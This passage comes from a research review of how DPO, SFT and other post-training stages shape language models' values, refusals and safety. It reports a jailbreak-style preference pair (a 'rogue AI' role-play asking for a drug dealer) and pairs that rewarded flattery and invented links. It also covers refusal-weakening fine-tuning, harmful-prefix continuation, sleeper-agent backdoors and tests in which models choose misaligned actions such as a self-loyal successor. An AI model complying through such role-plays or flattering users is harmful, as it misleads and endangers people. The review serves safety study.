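Arora and colleagues found that in models that could already follow instructions, DPO alone hardly changed how often the trained value appeared. Most of the effect came from a system prompt telling the model to express it. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, but the tests differ, and a value such as privacy may not come up in a poem about cryptocurrency. Arora and colleagues also trained only a small adapter.

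Spillover does appear, but mostly when DPO is combined with prompting. Models meant to express creativity also expressed innovation, and models meant to express justice also expressed fairness, but these pairs are near-synonyms. Other effects are harder to dismiss that way. Models trained and prompted for creativity refused fewer harmful requests, and the drop was larger than for deception or violence. All 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and validating. The prompt alone might have caused much of this, so these results are weaker evidence about DPO than Liu and colleagues' scores.

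When Arora and colleagues lowered β from 0.9 to 0.01 in the same experiments, the share of texts expressing creativity rose from 10% to 51%. A smaller β therefore allowed more change, as the DPO objective implies but contrary to what Bhatia and colleagues wrote about their own runs.

### A ranking of outcomes

A map shows which values move together but not which of two outcomes a model would choose. To study these choices, Mazeika and colleagues fitted rankings of outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, and they argue that the rankings reflect something inside the models. They trained linear probes to predict an outcome's mean utility and variance from a model's activations as it read a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted to the choices, although this does not show that the networks use the utility information in their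 activations.

When asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. As models grew, their utility for a gamble also came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. In decision theory, a consistent agent's utility for a gamble equals that average.

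Larger models' rankings also resembled one another more. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' pretraining data overlaps. If they are right, the ranking would be a good example of a structure that comes from pretraining and survives later stages. But every model they list is a chat model, and chat models tend to go through similar preference training, which could also explain the resemblance. The study cannot separate the two explanations because it does not include the same models at earlier stages.

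Fine-tuning can considerably change how a model ranks outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B answer each question as six people with profiles drawn from US census data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with supervised fine-tuning to match the assembly's choices between outcomes. The trained model's agreement with the assembly's majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open-ended questions, it chose its highest-ranked option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training.

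The gain in agreement is weaker evidence of a broad change than it seems, because the researchers drew the training and test questions from the same 373 outcomes. The model could have learned how an outcome ranked from a training comparison and used that in a test comparison. They also report a visible drop in political bias, which is better evidence of a broader change. The experiment does not show what DPO would do, since they used SFT with a target probability for each choice.

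### How stable are the rankings?

A ranking that changes whenever the question is reworded probably doesn't reflect an underlying structure. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels, and after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The utilities correlated strongly across all versions. Trhlik and colleagues found large shifts in exchange rates, but they changed the model's task, while Mazeika and colleagues kept asking the same bare question, so the two results are compatible.

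A more awkward problem is that the order of the options can affect the answer. For some pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and average the results, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. They argue that models have learned to express indifference by picking the same letter both times, since averaging makes the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the habit were a bias unrelated to indifference. Either way, the published rankings describe a model's choices with the effect of order averaged out, though that effect would be present in any single conversation.

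Other critics doubt that one ranking is enough to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices fit several orderings better than a single one. If so, DPO could change how often a model relies on each ordering without altering any of them, and a single fitted ranking would show this as a change in the model's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related problem in models' judgements about what other people want. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers were so inconsistent in this way that no single utility function could summarize them. The study concerns estimates about a user,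 so it does not directly refute claims about a model's own ranking.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) criticizes the method for relying on stated preferences. It instead infers models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the stated ones.

Zhou and Ackerman found that highly ranked outcomes do not make models write better, which points the same way. But when success would fund something plainly harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of decided comparisons against work done with no cause attached. So consequences could affect how well the models wrote, but the finer distinctions in their fitted rankings did not.

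### Rankings before and after DPO

No published study appears to have fitted a ranking of outcomes like Mazeika and colleagues' to the same model before and after DPO. The closest evidence on moral priorities comes from rankings of values in Olmo 3's checkpoints, which the next section covers. A few studies do track simpler preferences through DPO.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) measured how Olmo 3 models choose between risky options after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. It fitted the choices with prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, and found no systematic variation due to DPO. When the prompt stated the odds explicitly, the fitted parameters for the 7B Instruct model hardly changed. In a second version of the test, the parameters changed more, but one fell from 2.40 to 1.50 in the Instruct model and rose slightly in the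 two Think models. Several values for the Think models are exactly 1,000, apparently the upper limit of the fit, so the method could not have detected a further increase in them. Olmo 3's DPO pairs also focused on skills, so there was little reason to expect them to change how the models handle risk.

DPO can change how a model chooses between gambles when the preference pairs are about such choices. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) trained models to choose according to six different utility functions. Under logarithmic utility, for example, a certain $40 is better than an even chance of $10 or $100, although the gamble is worth $55 on average. Both SFT and DPO made the models' choices fit the assigned functions more closely, and DPO was more accurate overall. Preference pairs can therefore teach a model a consistent rule for ranking gambles. Training and testing used the same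 kind of choice, so the result does not show whether the models would become more cautious when giving financial advice.

*The Value Axis* (2026) comes closest to comparing a model's internals before and after DPO. It identifies a direction in a model's activations that tracks whether things are going well, and uses it to rank options. The researchers trained 50 copies of a model with DPO, each to prefer a different word. In 44 of them, the axis ranked the preferred word highest more often than before training, and the average increase across all 50 was 15.2 percentage points. When they trained ten models to avoid a word, the axis ranked that word lowest in 27.3% of cases, up from 21.9%.

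DPO thus changed an internal evaluation as well as the model's choice of words, which is evidence against the idea that it alters only the output. But pushing the activations for the preferred option along this axis did not make the model choose that option more often, while pushing them along a different direction did. The axis may reflect what the model has learned to prefer without causing the choice. A preference for one word is also much simpler than a ranking of outcomes. To change a ranking, DPO would have to change many comparisons at once and keep them consistent.

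## Values across the training stages of released models

In controlled experiments, researchers choose preference pairs to change a particular value. Developers of released models combine many datasets over several stages, mostly to improve skills, so a model's values may change unintentionally. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) ranked 265 values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after each stage of its training. The ranking changed most during SFT and DPO, and DPO undid some of the safety the model had gained in SFT. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on popular datasets seldom changes a model's values. The two results seem to conflict, but they are easier to reconcile because DPO mostly changed how often Olmo refused.

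### How the ranking works

The study uses 43,960 questions from an earlier dataset, each of which sets two values against each other. In one, a user who says they are helping police with a cold case asks how to recover files from a wiped hard drive, and the two values are "legal justice" and "experience sharing". A language model grades each answer on both values from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favor), guided by a sample answer for every grade. The value with the higher grade counts as the preferred one.

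The researchers then fit the Bradley-Terry model to these wins and losses, giving each value a strength that has the same role as an answer's reward. The method follows *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which also corrected for questions worded to favor one side. In that paper's results for GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" has a strength of 1.71 and "narrative restraint" −0.02, so dramatic craft should win about 85% of evenly worded contests. For Grok-4 the strengths are 3.69 and −3.41, so dramatic craft should almost always win.

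A single ranking of values describes some models much better than others. Hua and colleagues fitted rankings to models' answers on 90% of the questions and used them to predict the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. They also had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with four of the more predictable models. The higher-ranked value prevailed more often than chance, so the rankings have some predictive value beyond single answers.

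### From the base model to the finished assistant

After pretraining, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct goes through two rounds of SFT, first on written-out reasoning and then on ordinary instructions, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. To measure how much each stage changed the ranking of the model's values, the researchers computed Spearman's ρ between the value scores before and after it. A lower correlation means a larger change. DPO and the second round of SFT changed the ranking most, the first round of SFT changed it less, and reinforcement learning changed it least. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning had little effect because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

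The base model gave low priority to values the researchers call safe, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness". These rose during SFT, whose data included examples meant to teach safety. During DPO they fell again, while "goal orientation", "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" rose. After DPO, the model validated a user's psychosis in one test conversation.

The repeat of this model's training described earlier used a learning rate eighty times lower for DPO than for SFT. Evidently, DPO can reorder a model's priorities even at a low learning rate. A rank correlation measures only order, so it does not show how much more harmful the answers became. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured this directly by testing Olmo 3's 7B checkpoints on two sets of unsafe requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that were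 unsafe.

| Benchmark | Base | Instruct after SFT | Instruct, final | Think after SFT | Think, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 39.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| AILuminate | 35.4 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 13.8 | 15.3 |

DPO raised the share of unsafe responses in both the Instruct and the Think models, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. These changes went in the same direction as those in the value rankings, but the increase from DPO was small compared with the earlier reduction from SFT. The final Instruct model kept nearly all of SFT's improvement on SORRY-Bench and about five-sixths of it on AILuminate. One likely reason the rankings changed more is that many ranking questions are borderline, so a slightly less cautious model answers them differently while still refusing most plainly harmful requests.

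*Mind the (DH) Gap!* measured how Olmo 3 models choose between gambles and found no such consistent effect from DPO. It suggests that the first SFT stage may be the main source of the differences between the Instruct and Think models.

### Values or refusals?

The grading scheme counts refusals as evidence about values. For some values, such as "intellectual property rights", the sample answer with the top grade declines the request. In the cold-case question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and received 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. Legal justice scored higher because the model refused, regardless of how much weight the model gives to justice.

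To see how far refusals affect the rankings, the researchers gave each value a refusal score, the fraction of its top-graded sample answers that are refusals. They compared these scores with how 12 leading models ranked the values. Claude models ranked high-refusal values near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them near the bottom. A model's value ranking therefore partly reflects its general tendency to refuse.

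Sun, Conmy and Engels conclude in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short workshop paper from the same project, that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo's reduced tendency to refuse. They had predicted the changes without training the model. For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations on the rejected answer from those on the chosen one, then measured how well the difference aligned with each value's direction. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at ρ = 0.741, but they think the method was probably detecting the drop in refusals rather than separate changes in 265 values.

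The longer study therefore added a second test, using only questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not refuse and sample answers that are not refusals. Across the models the researchers trained, changes in values on this test still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. Values associated with caution still tended to rise or fall together, even where refusing was not the cautious answer. So training changed something broader than refusals, but the evidence for this is weaker than the first ranking seemed to provide. It also points to a common shift in caution more than to many separate changes of priority.

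A drop in refusals may still reflect a change in values. If the hen model used to decline to write advertisements for caged eggs and now agrees, it may care less about hens, or it may simply refuse less of everything. Hua and colleagues found some evidence that refusals work separately from a model's other priorities. When they reworded borderline requests to appeal to values that each model ranked highly, the models did not become more willing to help overall, though Grok-4 was a partial exception on one set of questions. They suggest that training can instil something like hard rules that override other considerations. If so, DPO could loosen a rule about refusing without changing most of a model's other priorities.

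### Tracing the change to the preference pairs

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for the source of such changes in Dolci, the collection of training data behind Olmo 3, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. They first ran SFT on Llama 3.1 8B with Dolci's examples, then passed the chosen and rejected answers from the pairs through the resulting model. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features, and grouped features that tended to occur together. If a group was more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, they predicted that DPO would make it more common in the model's own answers.

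The researchers then ran DPO and compared the results with their predictions. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed (R² = 0.9). A finer version, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci itself, so they show that the model learned what the preference pairs rewarded, but are weaker evidence about unfamiliar prompts. Many of the prominent features concerned formatting, stock refusal phrases and an assistant's tone of voice.

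Some preference pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a prompt that casts the model as a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer in some substance. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. Other clusters taught the model to flatter users who had nonsensical ideas about physics, or to add links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

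After DPO, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests than their SFT versions. (Goodfire used the older Tulu 3 preference data for the largest.) They also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that merely looked dangerous. DPO therefore made the models less inclined to refuse in general, which fits the explanation by Sun and colleagues. Part of the change was an improvement, since a good assistant should answer harmless questions.

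Bhalla and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing what the training rewarded. In their most consistent method, they replaced the reward r(x, y) with

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y),

where s measures how strongly an answer shows some concept and λ sets the size of the correction. A negative λ rewards the concept instead. Applied to refusals, this method made models refuse more harmful requests while keeping much of the gain in general ability from DPO. The loss of safety therefore depended on what the pairs rewarded, and DPO did not have to cause it.

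In September 2026, Ai2, which develops Olmo, acknowledged that preference training had made the model comply more with harmful requests and that Goodfire had traced part of the change to Dolci (Ai2, 2026). Ai2's account describes Goodfire's experiments but does not replicate them, and Goodfire sells software built on its method. The tests in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* are better confirmation that DPO made Olmo less safe.

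Training on preference pairs can make a model less safe even when the chosen answer in every pair is safer than the rejected one. The Olmo researchers ran DPO on such pairs, taken from Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Olmo became less safe. They explain that the chosen answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written. The DPO loss compares only the two answers in a pair, so it can make a mediocre answer more likely and a better answer outside the pair less likely.

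They also trained the SFT model on a smaller set of Dolci pairs, with the original labels and then with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The swapped labels moved the model's values toward refusal more than the original labels moved them away from it. The researchers infer that it is easier to make this model safer than to reverse what it learned in SFT, much as Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO mainly amplifies existing leanings. But if Dolci's chosen answers are generally of higher quality, as the design of Olmo 3's Think pairs suggests, swapping the labels also rewarded poorer answers, so the two runs differed in answer quality as well as in their direction on safety.

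### Gemini after supervised fine-tuning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the stages after SFT matter less. The researchers ran SFT with Gemini's own data on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared the results with the production models, which had gone through every stage. The two behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, on harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, and in a programming task that offered a chance to cheat. They were also similar on 50,000 prompts from real users. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against applying the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

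The post names reinforcement learning as a later stage and does not mention DPO, so it is only indirect evidence about preference training. Comparing a model only at the start and end of a process can also hide changes in between. On SORRY-Bench, DPO raised the rate at which Olmo's Instruct model gave unsafe answers and reinforcement learning then lowered it, so the net change was small, from 3.0% after SFT to 3.9% at the end.

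Attributing the behaviour to SFT also doesn't explain how it got into the SFT data. A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait from the trained model. It calls several of Gemini's traits "hereditary" and refers to the SFT examples as rollouts, meaning text that a model produced. If those examples came from earlier assistants, SFT could pass on values that an older model acquired through reinforcement learning or preference training.

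### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things at different stages, with different data.

| Study | What it measured | Data after SFT | Change after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Stances on 11 political and social topics | UltraFeedback or Anthropic's dialogues | Mostly small |
| *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* | Priorities among 265 values | Dolci pairs, then verifiable rewards | Large during DPO, small afterwards |
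| Bhalla and colleagues | Features of answers, and refusals | Dolci or Tulu 3 pairs | Fewer refusals |
| Google DeepMind | Safety-related behaviour | Gemini's later stages, including reinforcement learning | Small |

A model's stance and its priorities can change independently. A model may keep supporting abortion rights in the same share of its answers while becoming more willing to discuss sex with a user who might be a child. That change would appear in the value ranking but not in the stance measure. Refusals affect both measures. Bhatia and colleagues counted them as neutral answers, so a model that refused less could become less neutral without reversing its stance. In the value rankings, refusing less moves dozens of values up or down together.

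The value gap explains much of the remaining difference between the findings. The paired answers Bhatia and colleagues examined seldom differed in political position, whereas some of Dolci's pairs differed sharply in whether the answer complied with a harmful request. In both cases, DPO changed the model in the ways the paired answers differed. Olmo is therefore a counterexample to the broad claim that preference training barely moves values, at least if readiness to help with risky requests counts as a value, but it doesn't show that ordinary preference data changes a model's political views.

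The fall in safety during DPO could mean that the base model's old priorities resurfaced, or that DPO newly taught the model to comply, since the preference pairs rewarded compliance. The rankings would show the same return toward the base model's behaviour in either case.

### The limits of observing one pipeline

Olmo's SFT and DPO stages differ in data, length and learning rate as well as loss function, and DPO starts from the model SFT produced. The checkpoints therefore show when values changed, but not how much of the change the algorithm caused. For their experiments on single values, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained their own SFT models on value-neutral examples, partly because existing SFT might already have shifted the values they wanted to study.

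In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated some of these factors by training models along five paths. One used only SFT, and the others followed SFT with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. The training data came from survey questions that two social groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. The researchers varied each group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100%.

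In one experiment, researchers used SFT to give 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, and then trained each copy again with either SFT or DPO. When the new data was evenly split between the parties' answers, SFT removed the leaning, however strong it was, while DPO left it nearly unchanged. Reversing a strong leaning with DPO took a clear majority of examples from the other side.

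The reweighting formula predicts this difference. SFT teaches a model to reproduce the proportions in its data, so an even split moves every model toward 50%. DPO multiplies the model's existing odds, and evenly split preference pairs give a multiplier of 1, which leaves those odds unchanged. If a model gives the Democratic answer 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and β = 0.5, the ideal DPO solution reaches 50% only when 75% of the pairs favor the Republican answer. If the model starts at 99%, about 91% of the pairs must favor the Republican answer.

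With the data matched in this way, DPO preserves more of a model's starting preferences than SFT does. This is better evidence that DPO changes only the expression of values than finding little change during a released model's DPO stage. However, the result concerns multiple-choice survey answers, and enough opposing preference pairs still reversed the model's initial leaning.

Models trained with DPO before GRPO also exaggerated the majority view in their data less than models trained in the reverse order. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its answers vary little, which gives it less to learn from during GRPO. Something similar could partly explain why reinforcement learning had little effect on Olmo's values. Because Ai2 publishes Olmo's data, checkpoints and training recipes, researchers could test this by running the model's reinforcement learning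 stage directly after SFT and ranking the values again.

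## Tests of persistence: does the earlier behaviour come back?

Olmo's checkpoints do not show whether its older priorities resurfaced during DPO, and the same doubt applies to any claim that a model's earlier behaviour has come back. If training only hid a disposition, later training or unusual inputs should bring it back more easily than they could create it in a model that never had it. To test this, researchers need to compare the two models.

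### The relearning control

Suppose the hen model sides with the hens after DPO, but soon dismisses them again when fine-tuned on 50 answers that dismiss animal welfare. This shows little by itself, because 50 such answers might have the same effect on any model. The control is a second model that never leaned toward dismissing hens and gets the same DPO training and the same 50 answers. If the first model changes back after ten answers and the control needs forty, some of the old leaning probably survived DPO. If both need forty, the first model may simply have learned to dismiss hens from the new answers.

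The two models should also give dismissive answers at the same rate before retraining. Suppose each round of retraining doubles the odds of a dismissive answer. A model that gives such answers 5% of the time passes 50% after five rounds, while a model that starts at 0.1% needs ten. That gap could arise just because DPO left one model giving dismissive answers more often.

The control must also be able to write dismissive answers, which almost any large language model learns to do in pretraining. A control without this ability would be slow for a different reason, because it would have to learn the position before it could adopt it.

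The content of the retraining matters too. If the earlier behaviour returned after training on something unrelated, such as arithmetic, that would be better evidence that the disposition survived, because arithmetic problems do not teach that behaviour. A control would still be useful, since the extra training might make any model blunter. Without one, the restored toxicity in GPT-2 is weak evidence about what remained after DPO.

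### Wrappers and quick revival

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind with small networks in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They proposed that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper", a minimal transformation on top of an ability the model already has. In one experiment, they pretrained a transformer to count letters in a string, most often the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

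Fine-tuning seems to have left the model's original computation largely intact. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing between 5 and 15 neurons let the model count "a" again and made it worse at counting "b". In a related experiment, a higher learning rate did alter the original computation, but only when the data offered no shortcut.

Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on the original task, counting *a*. When fine-tuning had built on a closely related ability, the models recovered the original one within 100 to 1,000 steps. The slowest case took about 3,000. A control that had learned only to count *b* needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

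The researchers then studied models that write short children's stories. The models had learned in pretraining to include features such as a plot twist. The researchers fine-tuned them to leave twists out, using three methods and two learning rates, and then trained them to write twists again. The control's pretraining data had no stories with twists. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist.

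| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six fine-tuned models | 12–69 | 44–88 | 50–81 | 75–94 |
| The two that started at 12% | 12, 12 | 44, 56 | 69, 81 | 75, 81 |
| Control | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

In four of the six models, fine-tuning had left many twists in place, so their high scores after 30 steps are unsurprising. The two that started level with the control make a fairer comparison, and they recovered faster than it. But nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on about 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 steps is two to four stories. The training loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

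The control lacked the ability to write twists as well as the inclination, so the experiment shows that the fine-tuned models kept the ability, but not whether they were still disposed to use it. These experiments also used ordinary fine-tuning on example text rather than DPO. Developers do run DPO at low learning rates, where wrappers appeared most clearly, but DPO's changes in GPT-2 were far less localized.

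### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a general reason to expect old behaviour to return. They argue that models have elasticity, a tendency to revert toward the patterns of pretraining under further fine-tuning. They treat a language model as a compressor, because text that a model predicts well can be stored in fewer bits. The ideal code length is the sum of −log₂ p over the text's word pieces, where p is the probability the model gives to each. On this view, training on several datasets amounts to compressing them together with a limited number of weights, and the largest dataset has the most influence on how the model uses those weights.

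Let D₁ be a large pretraining dataset and D₂ a small alignment dataset, and suppose a little further training disturbs the model. Ji and colleagues derive that the model's fit to D₂ worsens faster than its fit to D₁, roughly in proportion to how much larger D₁ is:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂ (up to a constant),

where |D| is a dataset's size and Δ is the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, the model should drift about 10,000 times further from the alignment data.

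The theorem assumes the model trains on all the data at once. Real training happens in stages, and the most recent data can influence the model far out of proportion to its size. The proof also assumes every dataset follows the same heavy-tailed distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues list as the theory's main limitation.

Researchers tested two predictions. One was resistance, a pull back toward the pretrained model. To look for it, they saved copies of a model at three points during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This may not show a pull toward pretraining, because the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

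To test for rebound, researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, either cheerful film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up worse. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. It also appeared when negative training came first, so it does not depend on the first stage being the desirable one.

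Scores could have fallen faster in the models with more positive training partly because those models gave the negative examples lower probability, which made the gradients larger. Larger gradients do not explain why their scores also ended lower. Perhaps the positive examples also made these models better at telling the two kinds of text apart, so they then learned more from the negative examples. The scores measure sentiment or safety, not similarity to the pretrained model, so a low score does not show that a model returned to its pretrained state.

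One of these experiments uses DPO, but only to reverse the earlier training. Ji and colleagues used SFT to make models write positive reviews, then DPO with the negative reviews as the chosen answers, and saw the same pattern. They conclude that the choice of algorithm does not affect elasticity. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because it never tests how well a change made by DPO lasts.

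The hen model's dismissive stance came from SFT, and its pretraining data contained many views on farming. If elasticity pulls the model back toward pretraining, it would therefore express a mixture of positions, with no particular tendency to favour cheap eggs.

### Safety in the first few words

Some earlier behaviour comes back without retraining when an answer starts in an unusual way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few word pieces of an answer. Llama 2's 7B chat model opened 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with a short apology and refusal. The base model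 had already learned from pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could succeed by making answers more likely to start with one.

Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models' predictions at each token of harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so the chat model had largely kept the base model's predictions for the rest of the answer. When given the opening of a harmful answer, the chat model continued it about half the time.

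The researchers also fine-tuned two chat models on harmful and harmless data. A second version of each run used a loss that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully.

| Further training data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, openings protected | Gemma 1.1, ordinary | Gemma 1.1, openings protected |
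|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | | 1.8 | |
| Harmful answers | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Training on harmful data shows only that the models could relearn harmful behaviour quickly, and there was no control model that had never behaved that way. Training on the dialogue summaries is more informative, because they contain nothing that teaches a model to help with harmful requests. Llama 2 became much less safe after this training, as one would expect if it still had a disposition to comply beneath its refusals, but Gemma hardly changed. Training on any task where the right response is always to do as asked may also weaken refusals in general, even if no old disposition survived.

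Protecting the openings prevented most of the damage, with little harm to the new skills. This supports the view that safety in these models depends heavily on how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues also tried training Llama 2 on examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. The model then continued harmful openings less than 5% of the time, but deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training.

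Qi and colleagues studied finished chat models and did not isolate the effect of DPO. They attribute the problem in RLHF to rewarding a model only for answers it writes itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so nothing trains it to recover from one. DPO instead trains on the whole of each rejected answer, so its gradient reaches the later words too. But the loss depends only on the answer's total probability, which could fall a long way even if only the first word became less likely.

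*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version on three models, measuring how strongly each suppressed the word pieces of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. Standard DPO therefore affected more than the opening of an answer, and staging the training strengthened this later effect. The staged models were also better at stopping after a harmful opening. The depth of DPO's effect thus depends partly on how the training is done, but stronger suppression does not show that the old behaviour would be harder to relearn.

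Models may also carry a signal that an answer is harmful while they continue to write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through harmful answers, and examined the activations there. A linear probe separated harmful from harmless text more clearly further into the answer, and much more clearly at the marker than at the answer's last word. The method uses this signal to restore safe behaviour at any point in an answer. A model that continues a harmful text may therefore still have much of what it needs to refuse.

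Depth in an answer is different from depth in a network. The finding about refusals may also not carry over to other values, because refusals have stock openings. The hen model can begin an argument for or against cages with the same sentence about the history of farming, so a change confined to the first five words of its answer would be unlikely to reverse its position.

Planted behaviours make a useful test because researchers know that the disposition was there. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that behaviours they had planted in models survived safety training, but they did not test DPO separately. DPO can also easily miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances if no preference pair covers those circumstances.

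### Alignment data before post-training

If post-training is shallow, developers might get more lasting results by shaping a model earlier. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining. Liu and colleagues cite that work when they suggest that deeply embedded traits may hold up better against toxic prompts. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT largely sets a model's stances, which also suggests shaping the model at earlier stages.

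Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured how well such early training survives SFT and DPO. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI systems. For one model, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. In the test, models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in short scenarios, such as whether to make a successor system loyal to its developers or to itself.

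Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 45% of scenarios, and the model with the extra documents did so in 9%. On separate questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. All the models then went through the same SFT, followed by the same DPO run on 270,000 preference pairs, using Olmo 3's recipe. After this training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with the extra documents did so 9% of the time.

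The gap survived DPO, but the preference data was unlikely to close it. Only about a tenth of the pairs concerned safety, and those dealt mostly with misuse and toxic requests, not with AI systems that deceive or seek power, a mismatch that Tice and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore cannot show whether the effect would survive training on pairs that favoured the opposite choices. The scenarios were also simple choices between two options, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat the runs with different random seeds.

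One result suggests that what a model learns first does not always last. Training one model on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly raised its rate of misaligned choices to 51%. After SFT and DPO, it chose the misaligned action less often than a model trained without those documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily target a behaviour that appeared often in the earlier training data.

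The documents don't have to come early in the base model's training either. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of that training, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they spread ten times as many documents throughout. This makes it practical to add the documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and SFT in which a model is trained on more documents.

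Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used this stage to teach models about the document that sets out how they should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which document they had been taught about. In one demonstration, both models learned the same preferences among cheeses. One had earlier been trained on documents that explained those preferences by affordability, the other on documents that explained them by loyalty to America, and each applied its own reason to new cases.

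### How durable is midtraining?

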